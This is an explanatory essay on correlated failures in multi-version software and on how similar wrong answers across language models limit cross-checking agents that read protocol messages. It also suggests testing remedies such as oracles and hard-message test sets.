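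Extra versions can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority's output, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

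### Why isolation doesn't produce independence

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs whose authors never communicate or copy from each other can still fail on the same inputs, simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives

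```
P(one program fails)    = E[θ]
P(both programs fail)   = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)
```

If failures were independent, the second probability would be (E[θ])². The variance can't be negative, so the actual probability is at least that high. The two are equal only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

Suppose 90 percent of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10 percent are hard, with θ = 0.1:

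| Inputs | Share | θ | Adds to P(one fails) | Adds to P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0010000 |
| **All** | 100% | | **0.0109** | **0.0010009** |

If the two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.0109², or about 0.00012. The actual rate is about 0.0010, roughly eight times as high, and the hard inputs account for 99.9 percent of it. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 1.1 percent to 9.2 percent.

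A system can need many more versions when some inputs are harder than others. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the system needs 17 if difficulty varies across inputs by a plausible amount.

Majority voting makes an error more likely on inputs where θ is above one half. The same calculation applies to repeated runs of one language model. Suppose a message has two possible readings, and the model chooses the wrong one in 60 percent of independent runs. The majority of three runs is then wrong 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five runs 68.3 percent. Voting over repeated runs reduces errors only on messages the model reads correctly more than half the time.

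### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their model to programs that different methods produce. One team might use a different programming language or a different way of testing, and so find different inputs hard. If θA and θB are the failure probabilities for methods A and B, the joint failure rate is

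```
E[θA · θB] = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of an agent's messages contain amounts and half contain dates. Method A fails on 10 percent of amounts and 0.1 percent of dates, and method B does the reverse:

| Pair | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| Two programs from method A | 0.0050 |
| Prediction under independence | 0.0026 |
| One program from each method | 0.0001 |

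Each program fails on 5.05 percent of messages, so the entire improvement comes from their different weaknesses. Real methods are unlikely to complement each other this well. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation in only one experiment, which they call contrived, and a positive one in Knight and Leveson's data. They think it reasonable to expect some benefit even with a positive correlation, provided the second method is as good as the first, but a poor second method can cancel that benefit.

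### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

When two programs fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, a majority vote may have no correct result to choose, but comparing the outputs still shows that something is wrong. One critic argued that Knight and Leveson should have counted only similar errors as failures of the voting system. Knight and Leveson disagreed, because a system that produces no usable output has also failed. They also repeated the vote separately for each output and got the same results.

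Their definition is right for an aircraft system that must produce an answer. The critic's distinction between different and identical wrong results matters more for a tester, who only needs to know that a fault exists. Some working systems also rely on this distinction. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals near Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned red if two programs gave different results. Different wrong results would stop the trains, but identical ones could let them run into danger.

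The probability that a comparison of two programs misses a joint error is

```
P(missed) = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)
```

The second factor depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If a payment agent can interpret 500 only as euros or as cents, two agents that are both wrong always agree. Free-text summaries can be wrong in many ways, so two wrong ones may well differ.

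A comparison of more than two programs misses an error only if all of them give the same wrong answer, whereas a vote needs a majority to be correct. No more than eight of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so comparing all 27 would have revealed a difference every time any of them failed, assuming the gold program was right.

Comparing more programs doesn't help find inputs that every program gets wrong in the same way. For example, comparing the official MCP SDKs would miss the seven gaps that the Python and TypeScript SDKs share if all the other official SDKs had them too.

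### Language models that choose the same wrong option

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer. They used existing results from two public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and by Stanford's Helm project, on which models answer multiple-choice questions about many subjects. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same option:

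| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Helm, comparing two models would therefore miss about 60 percent of the questions on which both were wrong.

Models from the same company agreed more often, and on Hugging Face so did models with the same underlying architecture or of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. They estimate that on Helm, two models from different companies share a wrong answer 52 percent of the time if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74 percent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

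Choosing the less accurate pair would usually still be a mistake. Suppose the less accurate models are both wrong on 20 percent of questions, and the more accurate models are both wrong on 5 percent. Comparing answers would then miss errors on 10.4 percent of questions with the less accurate pair and 3.7 percent with the more accurate pair.

Company names are an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

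Part of the agreement could come from the questions. A plausible wrong option attracts many models, just as it attracts many people, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than if they chose at random. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all choose the right answer and the study would count it as a shared error. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a tester who compares two models misses an error they share.

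The study also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge that has made the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct, so every judge overrated models less accurate than itself. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they couldn't give credit for questions they had answered wrongly.

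Kim and colleagues cite two related results from 2025. Goel and colleagues found, using a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. The newest models Kim and colleagues name date from late 2024. Current models make fewer errors on such questions. It is still unknown whether the remaining errors are even more alike, and that can't be inferred from a trend among older models.

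### From exam questions to protocol messages

The 60 percent figure doesn't apply directly to agents that read protocol messages, because multiple-choice questions list the possible wrong answers and messages usually don't. Agents that misread a message could choose the same wrong meaning close to 100 percent of the time if a currency unit is missing, but much less often if the message is a vague request in free text.

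The source of the error may differ too. The benchmark questions mostly test knowledge, and a model can get them wrong because it doesn't know a fact. A protocol message can be unclear even to an expert because it leaves something out, such as the unit of an amount, so models have to guess. If they have learned from similar documentation that payment tools often use cents, they may well make the same guess. This is plausible, but benchmark scores can't confirm it.

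Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions. This is closer to an agent's work, since the model has to interpret two documents and return a number. They rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's rating deviated from the human one. The deviations of two models had a correlation of about 0.65. But every model's deviation is measured from the same human rating, so a person who rated one resume too harshly would make all the models appear too generous. The true correlation between the models' errors may therefore be lower.

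The resume study also shows how shared judgments could affect a whole market. Suppose each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each employer used a different language model, about 20 percent got none, which shows that the rankings of different models can be far from independent. The figure doesn't measure errors, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

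A direct study of protocol messages would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several models a few hundred messages with known meanings, run each model on each message repeatedly, and count how often two models choose the same wrong meaning. They would need to report results for missing units, ambiguous dates and free-text requests separately, because an average over all three would depend mostly on the mix of messages.

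### Finding errors that every reader shares

The most direct remedy is to decide what each message means before writing it, so that testers can detect a wrong payment even when all the agents agree on it. But somebody has to write these messages, so the set will be small compared with what a program can generate for differential fuzzing.

A small test set should concentrate on hard messages. In the example with easy and hard inputs, a random sample of 100 messages would contain only about ten hard ones, even though these cause nearly all joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a particular input, because this would take many independently written programs. Estimating it is more realistic with language models, since a tester can give one message to dozens of models and count how many misread it. The messages that many models misread can then go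 into a permanent test set. The tester still needs to know each message's correct meaning, because otherwise a message that every model misreads in the same way would seem to be the easiest of all.

Knight and Leveson checked the students' programs against a gold program from an earlier project, but its writers could still have made the same mistakes as the students. Knight and Leveson considered a fault common to all 28 programs possible but very unlikely. Such a fault would have added to the joint failures they counted, so it would have strengthened their conclusion. But a tester who uses a reference program to find faults will miss any fault that the reference shares with the program being tested.

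A bank's ledger is a better oracle for payments than another payment agent, because it records the amount without interpreting the message. The specification's schema can serve as the oracle for message-format rules, though it can itself be wrong.

Littlewood and Miller's result is a reason to compare models with different weaknesses. Testers should choose models by how often they make the same errors when interpreting messages with known meanings, since models from different companies may behave almost identically. Kim and colleagues encourage leaderboard operators to track these correlations, which they could calculate from answers they already collect. Even a well-chosen pair can misread a message in the same way, so using varied models reduces the number of hidden errors but doesn't put an upper limit on it.

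Changing the input can help expose a mistake that different models share. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight, who took inputs that had made a program fail and ran it again on slightly altered versions. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0 and 99 percent of the time. Similarly, if several models misread a message in the same way, rewording it, as in a metamorphic test, could make them disagree.

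Someone who has only the text of a specification is more likely than its author to write a test that exposes an unclear sentence, because the author knows what the sentence is supposed to mean and may not notice the problem. But people who write tests can have the same misconceptions as people who write programs. A second test author with the same idea of geometry, for example, would also have forgotten one of the two angles. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures.

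Some researchers have had the specification itself written twice. Knight and Leveson describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that found and repaired errors in two independent formal specifications by comparing them before any programming began. In another experiment, one person wrote all the specifications, using three different languages, so only the notation was independent. For an agent protocol, two people could independently write schemas from the same proposal and then compare them.

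Keeping people apart also prevents useful communication, though. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner partly because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defense against errors in the requirements. Protocol projects can avoid most of this problem by separating people only temporarily. Test authors can write a first draft from the specification alone and then discuss every disagreement with the people who wrote it.
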